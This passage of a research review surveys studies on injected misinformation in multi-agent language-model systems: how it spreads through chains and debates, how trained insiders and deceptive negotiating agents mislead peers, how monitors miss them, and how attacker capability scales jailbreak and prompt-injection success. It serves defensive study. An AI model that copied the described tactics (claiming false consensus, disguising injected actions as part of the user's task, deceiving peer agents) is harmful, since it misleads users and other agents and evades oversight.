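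The full procedure seems to make analysts more likely to accept the content. Their acceptance rate on the Charlie Hebdo rumours was 77.0% after the full procedure and 26.8% when one agent did everything from a single prompt. It was 63.5% without the director's criticism and 69.7% without the editor. According to the second paper, the procedures also differed in their prompts and number of model calls, so some of the 50-point gap may come from extra computation rather than the division into roles.

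More material did not always help the attacker. With GPT-4.1-mini as the analyst, acceptance was highest with 11 to 15 posts and fell with 16 to 20. The content also differed between these groups, so the number of posts may not be the cause.

The events were widely reported, so a model may have accepted some rumours because it already believed them and read them into the posts. The single-prompt result suggests that this effect is limited, since analysts accepted only about a quarter of the same rumours when the presentation was weaker. The original data also mark some of the rumours as unverified rather than false, so accepting these was unjustified but not necessarily mistaken.

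To find out how the posts influence models, the researchers showed each one alone to six open-weight models and identified the post that most increased belief in the rumour. Removing this post from the complete set lowered the log-odds of the rumour by 2.73 more than removing a random post did, a difference of about 15 times in the odds. It reversed the verdict in 15.5% of cases, compared with 4.8% for a random post. But inserting the same posts into ordinary reports of the event did not consistently increase belief, which shows that their effect depended on the surrounding story.

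Defenders cannot recognise such attacks by looking for posts with unusual influence, because decisive facts as well as misleading hints can change an agent's answer. In the artificial cases, when the researchers used the same procedure to write accounts whose evidence did establish the conclusion, the models' responses to individual posts varied about as much as in the misleading accounts, or more.

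The monitor therefore looks for support rather than influence. It checks whether any single post, if accurate, would establish the claim, and raises an alarm when the posts strongly promote a claim that none of them would establish. For the claim "the airport has closed", a post quoting the official notice would count as support, but any number of posts about delays and crowded terminals would not. The monitor flagged 91.1% of the attacks and only 4.4% of ordinary chronological reports.

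True claims presented by the same three-role procedure are harder for the monitor. It found an establishing post in only 38.8% of these cases, partly because it does not recognise support that several posts provide together. In the final evaluation, alarms came with a new option to answer "uncertain", and the share of correct decisions rose by between 5.6 and 29.0 percentage points. There were 158 rumours and 80 true claims, and "uncertain" counted as correct for a rumour, so an agent that never accepted a claim would have scored 66.4% (158 of 238). With the monitor, the four models scored between 68.3% and 76.8% on the version with fictional names, and lower with the original names. Much of the improvement could therefore come from agents accepting fewer claims, whether true or false.

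### Repetition that looks like independent agreement

The same experiment shows how easily agreement that looks like strong confirmation can arise without independent evidence. Five analysts read the same posts, reported on each rumour and decided by majority vote whether to accept it. They accepted between 60% and 75% of rumours, depending on the group of models. A judge that could read the original posts as well as the five reports accepted 58% to 70%.

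*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single source can also fill the search results. The researchers call the outcome a Mandela effect, the term for a false memory that many people share. They invented 540 claims about things that do not exist, such as a new member of a real pop group. In the main set-up, one fabricator promoted a claim to five honest agents over ten rounds, both in messages and in articles on a simulated web. Honest agents that accepted the claim published their own articles, which the others could then find.

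Qwen3-8B accepted 4.1% of the claims when asked directly and 84.4% after these interactions. Averaged over four Qwen models, the acceptance rate was 82.4% even for claims that broke a mathematical definition or a physical law, compared with 97.8% for highly plausible ones.

Most of this effect came through the articles. The researchers switched the agents' sources of information on and off, again with Qwen3-8B:

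| Available to the agents | Claims accepted |
|---|---|
| Memory only | 6.6% |
| Messages only | 27.5% |
| Messages and memory | 29.8% |
| Web search only | 85.0% |
| All three | 84.4% |
| Web search and messages | 88.2% |

An agent may doubt a claim from a peer but accept the same claim when a search returns it. However, the test favoured the articles because none of the other web pages mentioned the invented thing. A search could not find a page contradicting the claim until an agent wrote one.

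Adding fabricators raised acceptance only slightly. With five honest agents, it rose from 84.4% with one fabricator to 88.5% with five. In groups of ten, it rose from 83.4% with one fabricator and nine honest agents to 89.4% with five of each. One fabricator can publish several articles by itself, and an agent that treats each as a separate source will see broad agreement.

Yu and colleagues cite a real case from 2026 in which paid services published many promotional articles online for a nonexistent smart wristband, and several AI assistants then recommended it as a top choice. According to Khurana and colleagues, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that models normally prefer information with institutional backing, but that repetition by less credible sources can reverse this preference. Repetition does not always help, however. In Hu and Qu's experiment, spreading an assertion over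 six lines misled the models less often than stating it once.

How much a second report should count can be worked out with Bayes' rule. The strength of a report is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of receiving the report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of receiving it if the claim is false. For two reports,

odds after both = odds before × ratio of the first report × ratio of the second, given the first

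Suppose an agent initially gives a claim a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Each of its sources would report the claim with 80% probability if it were true and 20% if it were false, so the first report has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. If the second source judged the claim independently, its report also has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%.

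If the second source copies the first, it would give the same report whether the claim was true or false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 50%. If the second source instead copies half of the time and otherwise judges the claim independently, the chance that it matches the first report is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. The ratio is then 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, and the probability rises to 60%.

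An attacker who wants the claim believed will send the first report in any case, so that report is worth nothing either.

| Origin of the two reports | Ratio of the first | Ratio of the second | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sources | 4 | 4 | 80% |
| Second source copies half of the time | 4 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Second source always copies | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| An attacker sends both | 1 | 1 | 20% |

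The receiving agent sees two agreeing messages in every row. If it mistakes copies of one report for independent reports, its error grows with the number of copies. With five copies of one honest report, it would multiply the odds by 4⁵ and arrive at 99.6%, when the right answer is still 50%.

To know which row applies, the agent would have to find out where each sender got its information. The system would need to record which documents and messages each agent had read before writing its report. Comparing the reports' wording is not enough, because an attacker can rephrase a copy, and two honest observers may describe the same thing in similar words. Hu and colleagues suggest that agents also pass on which fragments support a conclusion and which connections they added themselves. A later agent could then see that five reports rest on the same posts, or that all of them depend on an inference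 that no post supports.

The agent would also have to judge whether the original source would have reported the claim even if it were false, which it can't tell from the number of messages. As with stated confidence, it would need the source's real track record or a check against evidence that the source does not control.

Even separate sources may not be enough if the same model reads them. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes even when they have no contact, as in Batra and colleagues' reflection control, so the second agent's report should count for less than the first.

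## What happens when an accepted claim is passed on

An agent that accepts an injected claim uses it when writing its next message, which other agents then read. They may repeat the claim, give it less weight, or correct it. The claim may also change their judgment even if they don't mention it.

### A judgment passed down a chain

In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) followed injected content through chains of three agents. They used Taiwan's 2025 recall campaigns, which sought to remove elected officials before their terms ended. For each of 32 officials, an agent read Wikipedia articles and posts from the officials' Facebook pages, then rated its support for the recall on a seven-point scale. It passed the rating, its confidence and a short reason to the next agent, which read the same official material. The injected content was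 ten real comments from the social network Threads, most of them in favour of recall.

The chains combined GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in all six orders, and three further chains used a single model throughout. Whether an official deserves to be recalled has no agreed answer, so the researchers measured influence rather than accuracy. They rescaled the ratings to run from −1 to +1 and compared each chain with an identical one in which nobody saw the comments:

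shift = rating with the comments in the chain − rating at the same position without them

When only the first agent read the comments, the average shift was 0.171 for that agent, 0.105 for the second and 0.078 for the third. One step on the seven-point scale equals 0.333, so the first agent moved by about half a step and the third by about a quarter. The second agent's shift was 61% of the first's, and the third's was 74% of the second's. A chain of three agents is too short to tell whether the influence would disappear in a longer one. When all three agents could read the comments, the average shift in the second and third was 0.032 higher, but still smaller than in the first.

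The official material seems to have weakened the influence. In 366 of 576 handoffs, the rating an agent received differed from the one its model gave after reading only that material. The agent changed the rating in 42% of these handoffs. On average, it moved 24% of the way back to its model's own rating, and it moved further when the gap was wider. Agents were more likely to copy the rating if the sender ran on the same model (76%) than on a different one (53%).

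Hsu and colleagues call this return re-anchoring. They have not ruled out that agents drift towards their model's general leaning rather than its reading of the particular case. The result also depends on every agent having the complete evidence, because an agent that receives only its predecessor's summary has no separate evidence to return to.

The written reason accounted for most of the influence. When agents passed on complete messages, the later agents' ratings differed from their models' own ratings by an average of 0.097. The difference was 0.067 when they passed on only the reason, and 0.021 when they passed on only the rating and confidence. This fits Batra and colleagues' results, although here too the reason could state the conclusion in words.

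### Influence without a visible claim

The messages contained little sign of the comments. A GPT-4.1 judge checked whether each agent's reason restated specific claims from the ten comments. Of the 288 agents that had read the comments at the start of a chain, only 14 (4.9%) restated any. The other 274 still shifted by an average of 0.147. These figures imply that the 14 shifted by about 0.6 each, so a search for restated claims would find the largest shifts but miss about four-fifths of the total influence.

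The reasons did become more negative in tone, from −0.032 to −0.128 on a scale from −1 to +1. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the comments influenced the agents through tone rather than argument. However, the judge did not count arguments that the agent could have taken entirely from the official material, so it would have missed a change in which official facts the agents emphasised, which the comments may have caused. A more reliable audit would run the agent again without the outside content and compare the two judgments, as the experiment does.

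### One misinformed debater

Each agent in a debate reads responses from several peers, so agents that have not accepted a claim can outvote one that has. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a debate's resistance comes from this outvoting and how much from the discussion. None of the agents tries to deceive the others, but some read a false passage that the prompt presents as extra information.

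The passages come from MINT, a dataset the researchers built from 1,142 questions on commonsense reasoning (WinoGrande), moral judgment (ETHICS) and facts that take several steps to find (Complex Web Questions). For each question, Llama 3.3 70B wrote a plain false statement that supported a wrong answer, then rewrote it in eight ways, including as clickbait, rumour, satire and propaganda, which produced 10,278 passages in total. The researchers tested the open-weight models Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B.

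A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and task. Irrelevant passages and meaningless filler changed it by at most 6 points, with one exception. Style had a smaller effect than content. Depending on the style, the odds of a wrong answer were 0.67 to 1.28 times the odds with the plain false statement.

This effect is not negligible, though Becker and colleagues consider it modest and used only plain statements in the debates. If the plain statement caused errors on half of the questions, the least effective style would cause them on 40% and the most effective on 56%. That gap is nearly as large as the one between news and rumour in Zhan and colleagues' experiment. Some of the gap may come from changes in content, since human reviewers judged that about a quarter of the passages in a sample did not faithfully convey the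 intended false fact.

In the debates, three copies of one model discussed a question for up to five turns. The group's answer was decided either by vote or by "consensus", defined as the last speaker's final answer. The debates used only passages that two judge models had confirmed supported the wrong answer, and these were more misleading than average. For comparison, three copies answered separately, and the majority answer was taken as the group's. The same number of copies had read the false passage in both conditions.

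With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than this vote among separate answers. On the moral questions, debate was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models when the debaters voted. The group's apparent resistance to a single misinformed member therefore came from the other members outnumbering it.

A simple calculation shows how much outnumbering can achieve. Suppose that uninformed agents, those who have not read the passage, are right with probability p, misinformed ones with probability q, and their errors are independent. With one misinformed agent out of three, the majority is right with probability

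p² + 2p(1 − p)q

If p is 80% and q is 30%, one misinformed agent lowers the result from 90% to 74%, two lower it to 43%, and three lower it to 22%. Real groups will differ from these figures because copies of one model do not make independent errors, but a vote offers little protection once most voters have accepted the claim.

The misinformed agent had more opportunities to change a peer's answer because it disagreed with a given peer in 50–93% of cases, compared with 7–39% for an uninformed agent. When it did disagree, uninformed peers adopted its answer no more often than they adopted an uninformed dissenter's. In the first exchange, they usually adopted it less often, partly because an uninformed dissenter tended to have the correct answer.

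Other agents also adopted the misinformed agent's answer more often when it spoke last in each turn (24–62% of cases) than when it spoke first (0–17%). Part of this difference may be due to timing. If later speakers can read earlier messages in the same turn, those who still disagree with the first speaker have already read its message once without adopting its answer.

### When discussion corrects a false claim

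Debate improved accuracy when two or three of the three agents had read the false passage. Compared with a vote among separate answers, debate followed by a vote was up to 24 points more accurate, and debate with consensus was up to 29 points more accurate. These gains came from GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B on all three tasks. Llama 3.3 improved only in some conditions and did 7 points worse on WinoGrande. Even where debate helped, groups of three misinformed agents finished 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had not read the passage.

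When every agent in a group has read the same falsehood, none has better information to share, so the gain must have another cause. Debaters answer several times, while the agents in the comparison answer only once. A debate used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, compared with 900 to 4,800 for the separate answers. Some of the improvement might therefore come simply from reconsidering the question. Becker and colleagues did not test this with a control like Batra and colleagues' reflection condition.

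Their result also seems to conflict with Batra and colleagues' debates, which mostly entrenched an initially wrong majority. The difference may be due to where the error came from. Batra and colleagues' agents were given nothing misleading to read, so their wrong answers reflected the model's own tendencies. In MINT, the model may switch away from the right answer only because of the passage, so further discussion could bring that answer back.

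On this account, discussion moves a group towards what its model would say without the injected content. It corrects a false claim if the model knows better, and entrenches the claim if the model already finds it plausible or knows nothing about the subject. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some support. Its agents started with different facts and positions on contested yes/no questions. In 59–76% of cases, the majority's position after the debate matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly. This is only a moderate tendency, because two unrelated yes/no answers would often match by chance.

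A correctly informed agent can also help the group. On WinoGrande, giving one of three agents a true passage produced 48–81% of the gain from giving it to all three. Giving one agent a false passage caused only 25–28% of the loss from misinforming all three. The advantage of true over false information was smaller on Complex Web Questions, and absent there for GLM-4.7-Flash.

Whether voting or consensus works better depends on how many agents have accepted the claim, which a designer seldom knows in advance. With one misinformed agent, voting was 6 to 13 points more accurate than consensus for all models on the moral questions and for GPT-OSS-120B on WinoGrande. Most of the difference came from debates in which the misinformed agent spoke last and so decided the answer. With three misinformed agents, consensus was about as accurate as voting or up to 9 points better.

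A group can reach the correct answer while some of its misinformed agents still hold the wrong one. In WinoGrande debates among five agents, only 10–36% of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one. If agents keep memories between tasks, those that were outvoted but not persuaded could bring the false claim into the next discussion.

### When the refuting facts disappear

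A group can also lose the information it needs to reject a claim. Wan and colleagues split the background to each issue into short factual statements, gave each agent some of them, and checked which ones still appeared in the agents' messages after each round. Over three rounds, groups lost between 22% and 72% of the facts that mattered for judging the issue, depending on the model, the type of issue and whose messages each agent could read. Discussion caused much of the loss. On news topics, GPT-4.1 agents lost 19.2% of these facts when they revised their answers alone and 67.8% when they read one another's messages.

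The researchers then added a malicious agent to groups of GPT-4.1 agents discussing news. GPT-5 wrote a piece of misinformation based on each article. The malicious agent received this as evidence and argued against the position of the other agents, who each had part of the true story. GPT-4.1 recognised every piece of misinformation when it had the complete article for comparison, so the honest agents together had enough information to reject it.

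The misinformation appeared in 58.9% of the groups' final outputs and in the conclusions of 37.4% of the honest agents. When it entered the discussion early, only 12.6% of groups reached a final conclusion without it. These rates may be somewhat too high, because the GPT-5 judge was told to count partial statements and implications but was not told to exclude messages that mentioned the claim in order to reject it.

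Wan and colleagues report that groups with a malicious agent retained 19.3% of the important facts after three rounds, compared with 46.5% for groups without one. However, the 46.5% figure matches their result for a different dataset of personal moral dilemmas. Their result for news without an attacker is 32.2%, so the drop within the same dataset is probably about 13 points rather than 27.

They argue that losing facts helps misinformation spread. This is plausible, because an agent can't use a contradicting fact that its peers no longer mention. But they didn't vary how many facts the agents retained, so the experiment doesn't show this. The malicious agent may have separately caused both the loss of facts and the spread of its claim. GPT-4.1 lost more facts than the other two models tested, perhaps because it writes shorter summaries.

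### What an insider achieves with messages alone

Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, trained an adversarial agent to influence a particular group, using records of how the group's members had responded in earlier discussions. In each debate, it joined three honest agents running Qwen3.5-9B, one of which had instructions to be suggestible. They discussed 400 questions from MMLU-Pro, and the adversarial agent argued for a chosen wrong answer.

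The honest agents answered 68.9% of the questions correctly without the insider and 25.4% with it. These figures exclude the insider's own answers, so the entire loss comes from its effect on the others. In the same role, the same model without special training reduced accuracy only to 61.0%, which suggests that a wrong peer does limited harm unless its arguments are well suited to that particular audience. The trained insider presented apparent derivations, asserted its answer confidently and claimed that the group had already agreed on it.

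A language model monitoring the debates identified the insider in only 13.0% of them. It also flagged an agent as the insider in 20.5% of debates that had none, so a flag was weak evidence that an insider was present.

Three existing methods of filtering or restricting messages raised accuracy under attack to between 32% and 46%. Training the honest agents on examples of the attack raised it to 68.8%, but Ju and colleagues did not retrain the insider to overcome this defence.

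They also tested the insider in a game where agents start at random positions on a line and try to agree on a single position within ten rounds. The honest agents succeeded in 45.8% of games without the insider and 14.0% with it. The insider had the largest effect when it could message every honest agent and no effect when it could message only one. A single intermediary therefore contained the attack, although the insider in this game was trying to prevent agreement, not to get others to repeat a claim.

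*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo et al., 2026) compared persuasion, deception and threats between pairs of agents. In one setting, two assistants negotiated a meeting time for their users. The assistant under test got its preferred time in 2.7% of runs when it negotiated fairly, 36.3% when told to persuade, 53.5% when told to use threats and 69.7% when told to deceive. The two assistants failed to agree in 34.9% of runs with persuasion, 44.7% with threats and 13.4% with deception.

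In another setting, two research agents shared a forum, and one had a hidden aim of steering the other towards an unproductive line of work. The targeted agent moved substantially in that direction 21 percentage points more often than in runs without the hidden aim. The increase was more than 62 points when both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but small or undetectable for several other attacker models.

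In further tests, the target had to approve or reject requests. It usually recognised and disregarded threats, but false claims often led it to approve. That an agent resists open pressure is therefore little evidence that it will resist injected claims. All of these experiments involved two agents, so they do not show whether a misled agent would mislead a third.

### Alarms and warnings

Agents with email accounts and shared channels can spread a claim far beyond one discussion. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents persistent memory, email and access to the chat service Discord, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. In a follow-up test, a researcher posed as an agent's owner, reported an invented emergency involving accusations against a named person, and asked the agent to spread the news as widely as possible. The agent emailed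 its entire contact list and tried to post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but the post failed only because of an unrelated account suspension. Within minutes, several recipients asked the researcher about the message.

The agent had instructions to spread this claim. In another incident, the same agent passed on harmful content without being instructed to. An attacker had persuaded it to adopt a set of rules stored in an online document, which the attacker could still edit. When another agent asked about the rules, the first agent shared the link and explained them. Sharing a link adds a risk, because the attacker can change the content after the agents have accepted it.

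Agents can also pass on warnings. A researcher separately asked two agents to move a file, and one complied while the other refused. When they later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, the agent that had refused told the other that the request was part of a pattern of manipulation. The agent that had complied then decided to stop complying with such requests from that researcher. Nobody had told them to discuss the requests. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, while the agent that sent the false alarm ran on Kimi K2.5, so the difference in behaviour may be partly due to the models.

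The warning was useful because the agent that gave it had received the same request and judged it separately. In another test, the same two agents had no such independent information. A researcher posing as their owner emailed them to say that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both correctly rejected the message, and each treated the other's agreement as confirmation. But they had checked the story by asking the Discord account whether it was genuine, which would have reassured them both even if an impostor had controlled the account.

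## The capability of the attacking model

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers varied the messages but not the model that wrote them. A more capable attacker model might write more convincing messages, and in an adaptive attack it might also learn more from each failure. Most of the evidence for this comes from attacks on single models.

### The capability gap

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and defended models. It studied jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model write harmful content that it would normally refuse to write. The defended model therefore received each attack as a user's request, not as a message from another agent.

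The 22 attackers were open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Models with safety training often refuse to write attacks, so the researchers first removed this training by fine-tuning the attackers on harmful examples. The 29 defended models were the same 22 in their original form and seven closed models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and a request counted as a success if any attempt worked. For each pair of attacker and defended model, the researchers used the result from the most successful of four attack methods.

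An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro. Defended models with higher scores were generally harder to break, and their vulnerability fell sharply once they outscored the strongest attacker, which scored 62%. To combine the two trends, Panfilov and colleagues define the capability gap as

δ = logit(A) − logit(D), where logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Here A and D are the MMLU-Pro scores of the attacker and the defended model. The gap is positive when the attacker is more capable. Subtracting the raw scores would treat an improvement from 20% to 30% as equal to one from 89% to 99%, although the second removes nearly all remaining errors. In logits, the second improvement is more than four times as large.

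For each defended model, the researchers then fitted a line that predicts the attack success rate (ASR) from the gap:

logit(ASR) = kδ + b

The slope k shows how much the attacker's capability matters. The intercept b gives the success rate of an equally capable attacker, and it varies widely, partly because developers train their models differently.

Llama 3.1 8B, the defended model, scores 41%, and its line has a slope k of 1.45 and an intercept b of −0.43. The strongest attacker, Qwen2.5 72B, scores 62%. The logits of the two scores are −0.36 and 0.49, a gap of 0.85, so the line gives 1.45 × 0.85 − 0.43 = 0.80, the logit of a 69% attack success rate. Vicuna 7B scores 21%, which gives a gap of −0.96 and a predicted rate of 14%. For an attacker with the same score as the defended model, the predicted rate is 39%.

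The same line shows how a deployed model could become less secure without changing. If the line held beyond the range the researchers tested, an attacker scoring 80% would break Llama 3.1 8B on 89% of requests. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting existing systems whenever a much stronger open-weight model appears.

They also forecast that human attackers will become less effective as models overtake them. The forecast assumes a human score of 89.8% and uses k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, which implies a 31% success rate against an equally capable model. However, the published fits for the 23 models on which they base the forecast have a median k of 1.45 and a median b of 1.23, which implies a 77% success rate. Success would still decline as models improved, but from a much higher rate.

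The curve also fits some models better than others. It explains 75% of the variation in success rates for Llama 3.1 8B but only 29% for o3, which was more capable than every attacker in the study. MMLU-Pro measures attacking ability only indirectly, so a small model trained specifically to attack could do much better than its score predicts.

### Which abilities help an attacker

Panfilov and colleagues compared the attackers' success with their scores in different subjects. Success correlated most strongly with scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, which the researchers define to include psychology, philosophy and health, and less strongly with scores in science and engineering. They suggest that good attackers may rely on psychological insight and persuasion, as human con artists do.

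The correlations are weak evidence for this explanation, as the researchers partly acknowledge. Capable models do well in nearly every subject, so all the correlations are high, and a multiple-choice psychology test doesn't measure persuasion. The science scores may also be less reliable, because the models had to answer without writing out any working, which makes calculations harder. Qwen2.5 32B's chemistry score rose by 18 points after its safety training was removed, which should not have taught it chemistry, while its psychology score fell by 3. Such noise would weaken the correlation with science even if scientific ability mattered just as much.

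Capable attackers may owe some of their advantage to following format instructions rather than to persuasion. The attack methods required prompts in a fixed format, and the researchers counted an attempt as failed if the attacker did not follow it. The weakest models may therefore have failed some attempts before the defended model read anything.

In each attack, a second model, the judge, rated the defended model's replies and sent the ratings back to the attacker. When the researchers kept the attacker fixed and used a more capable judge, the success rate over 25 attempts hardly changed, so a better judge did not make up for a weaker attacker. Better judges only helped to pick out the most promising attempt.

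### Injected instructions

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a similar comparison for injected instructions. Their attacker is a group of 16 agents that all run on the attacker model. The agents write different versions of the injected text, test them on the defended agent, and share notes and their best results. They start with a library of strategies that worked against an older Gemini model.

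The table shows the percentage of the 100 scenarios in which the defended model resisted the first 150 attempts (ARR@150). The last column gives the rate after all 320 attempts, which the researchers report only for the strongest attacker. A lower number means a more successful attack.

| Defended model | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Argon, 320 attempts |
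|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 7% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 7% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Average | 42% | 42% | 39% | 23% | 12% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 76% of scenarios against the weakest attacker and 34% against the strongest. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario against the three Flash models. When the attacker was another copy of Gemini 4 Argon, it resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 attempts by the attacker and 66% after 320. The three open-weight models at the bottom of the table resisted so rarely that a stronger attacker could make little difference.

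Nearly all of the effect comes from Argon. The three Flash attackers differ little, and several results are out of order. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted slightly more often against its own copy than against the older 3.6 Flash. With 100 scenarios, chance alone could move a rate near 75% by about 8 points in either direction. The table also gives 11% for 3.8 Flash attacking 3.6 Flash, while another part of the study gives 17% under what seem to be the same settings. The table supports the conclusion that Argon is a much better attacker, but not a ranking of the other three.

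The study reports no general benchmark scores for these models, so it can't be used to calculate their capability gaps. Its results have roughly the same form as Panfilov and colleagues' curve, in which a better attacker multiplies the odds of success. Replacing 3.8 Flash with Argon as the attacker multiplied those odds by about 5.2 against both 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, and by 4.0 against 3.6 Flash. The other defended models resisted too rarely or too often for a useful comparison.

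Kurakin and colleagues also tried three open-weight attackers and compared all the attackers' success with their scores on ExploitBench, which measures how well models exploit software vulnerabilities. Argon scored highest on the benchmark (87%) and was the best attacker. But GLM-5.3, which scored 54%, was no better at attacking than Kimi K3, which scored 32%; both succeeded against Argon in about 3% of scenarios. Skill in one kind of cyberattack is therefore only a rough guide to skill in another. These successes against Argon also show that an attacker can occasionally get past a leading closed model using a model that anyone can download.

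The numbers in the table do not measure the risk to a deployed system. The scenarios are synthetic, the injected instructions ask only for harmless actions, and each model under attack is a single agent with tools. For the Gemini models, the researchers switched off the usual safety filters and external defences. In a separate test with these defences on, GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, an older benchmark, and succeeded in six within 25 attempts. The scenarios, attacker and number of attempts differ from those in the table, so the low rate does not show how much the defences helped.

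### Learning from earlier attempts

The strongest attacker also benefits most from experience. In the main table, the library of strategies stayed the same throughout. Kurakin and colleagues repeated the attacks on Gemini 3.8 Flash without a library, and then with one that started empty and grew whenever an attack succeeded. These are the defended model's resistance rates after 150 attempts:

| Strategies available to the attacker | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
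|---|---|---|
| Fixed library from attacks on an older Gemini | 73% | 34% |
| No library | 91% | 35% |
| Library that starts empty and grows | 61% | 5% |

The fixed library helped 3.8 Flash considerably but made almost no difference to Argon, which apparently found equally good strategies by itself. The main table therefore understates the stronger attacker's advantage, which is 39 points with the fixed library and 56 points in both other conditions.

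Argon succeeded in 95% of scenarios when it could reuse what had worked in earlier ones. This condition is closer to a real attack on many similar agents, because an attacker would have no reason to discard a successful method after each target. However, it makes the average success rate depend on the number and order of the scenarios, since the attacker knows more when it reaches the later ones.

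The researchers read records of the attacks to find out what Argon did differently. Its agents checked the shared results more often and moved to promising approaches sooner. They were also better at making the unwanted action look like a necessary part of the user's task, and at rephrasing text that had made the defended model suspicious. The first advantage, organising the search better, would not help an attacker who could send only one message.

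An attacker can partly make up for lower capability with information about the defended model. When the 3.8 Flash attacker could read the defended model's private reasoning, Argon's resistance fell from 100% to 92%, and 3.8 Flash's fell from 73% to 61%. Agents in a debate normally explain their answers to one another. These explanations might help an adversarial agent in the same way, although they may leave out much of the private reasoning.

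*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) also found that success depends heavily on repeated attempts. The study paired three attacker models with three defended models in 21 scenarios, for 945 contests in total. Attackers succeeded in 0–1% of contests in the first round, and in 7.9–16.8% when they had 15 rounds. A test with a single attempt would have shown almost no difference between the attackers.

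The three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful texts as the best one alone. This suggests that attackers have different strengths, which one overall capability score can't fully describe. But the three together also had three times as many contests, and the best attacker might have found more texts with that many.

### Who writes the false claim

Experiments on injected claims usually give the attacking model only one attempt, so they measure how well it writes but not how well it searches for a claim that works. For the MINT dataset, Becker and colleagues had three models write plain false statements about the same questions and then tested each model on all three sets. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a single agent lost after reading a statement.

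| Task and reader | Writer: Llama 3.3 70B | Writer: GLM-4.7-Flash | Writer: GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts: Llama 3.3 70B | 12.6 | 15.4 | 19.4 |
| Facts: GLM-4.7-Flash | 15.7 | 24.6 | 26.0 |
| Facts: GPT-OSS-120B | 12.1 | 22.3 | 26.2 |
| Moral judgment: Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9 | 35.5 | 32.5 |
| Moral judgment: GLM-4.7-Flash | 43.3 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| Moral judgment: GPT-OSS-120B | 31.7 | 45.9 | 41.2 |
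| Commonsense: Llama 3.3 70B | 16.8 | 32.5 | 33.2 |
| Commonsense: GLM-4.7-Flash | 29.3 | 49.9 | 50.3 |
| Commonsense: GPT-OSS-120B | 23.6 | 49.0 | 50.0 |

Llama's statements reduced accuracy the least for every reader on every task. The average loss over the nine rows was 24 points with Llama as the writer and 37 with each of the other two writers. The choice of writer mattered about as much as the choice of reader, as the average loss was 25 points when Llama was the reader and 39 when GLM was.

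Llama 3.3 is the oldest of the three models, so the result fits the idea that newer and more capable models write falsehoods that do more harm. GLM and GPT-OSS did about equally well as writers. But three models are too few to establish a trend, and Becker and colleagues did not compare the models' general capability.

It is also possible that the better writers did more damage only because they followed the instructions more often, and that their successful passages were no more convincing than Llama's. The task was to write a statement supporting a particular wrong answer, and Llama often failed to do this. Two other models checked Llama's passages, including the rewritten versions, and agreed that a passage contradicted the correct answer and supported the wrong one in only 27% of cases for the factual questions and 37% for the moral ones. On the moral and commonsense tasks, passages that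 passed this check lowered accuracy three to seven times as much as those that failed.

### Persuasion over several messages

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, measured persuasion more directly. They took 475 claims from four collections of arguments and online debates. The reader, Llama 3.1 8B, rated its support for each claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Another model then argued for the claim, in one message or over three rounds, and the reader rated the claim again. The table shows the average change in rating.

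| Writer | One message | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |

The more capable models were clearly more persuasive over three rounds, but they lost most of that advantage when they could send only one message. Cheng and You report that the larger models varied their messages more from round to round. Capability made more difference when the model could respond to what had happened before, as in the attacks by Kurakin and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues.

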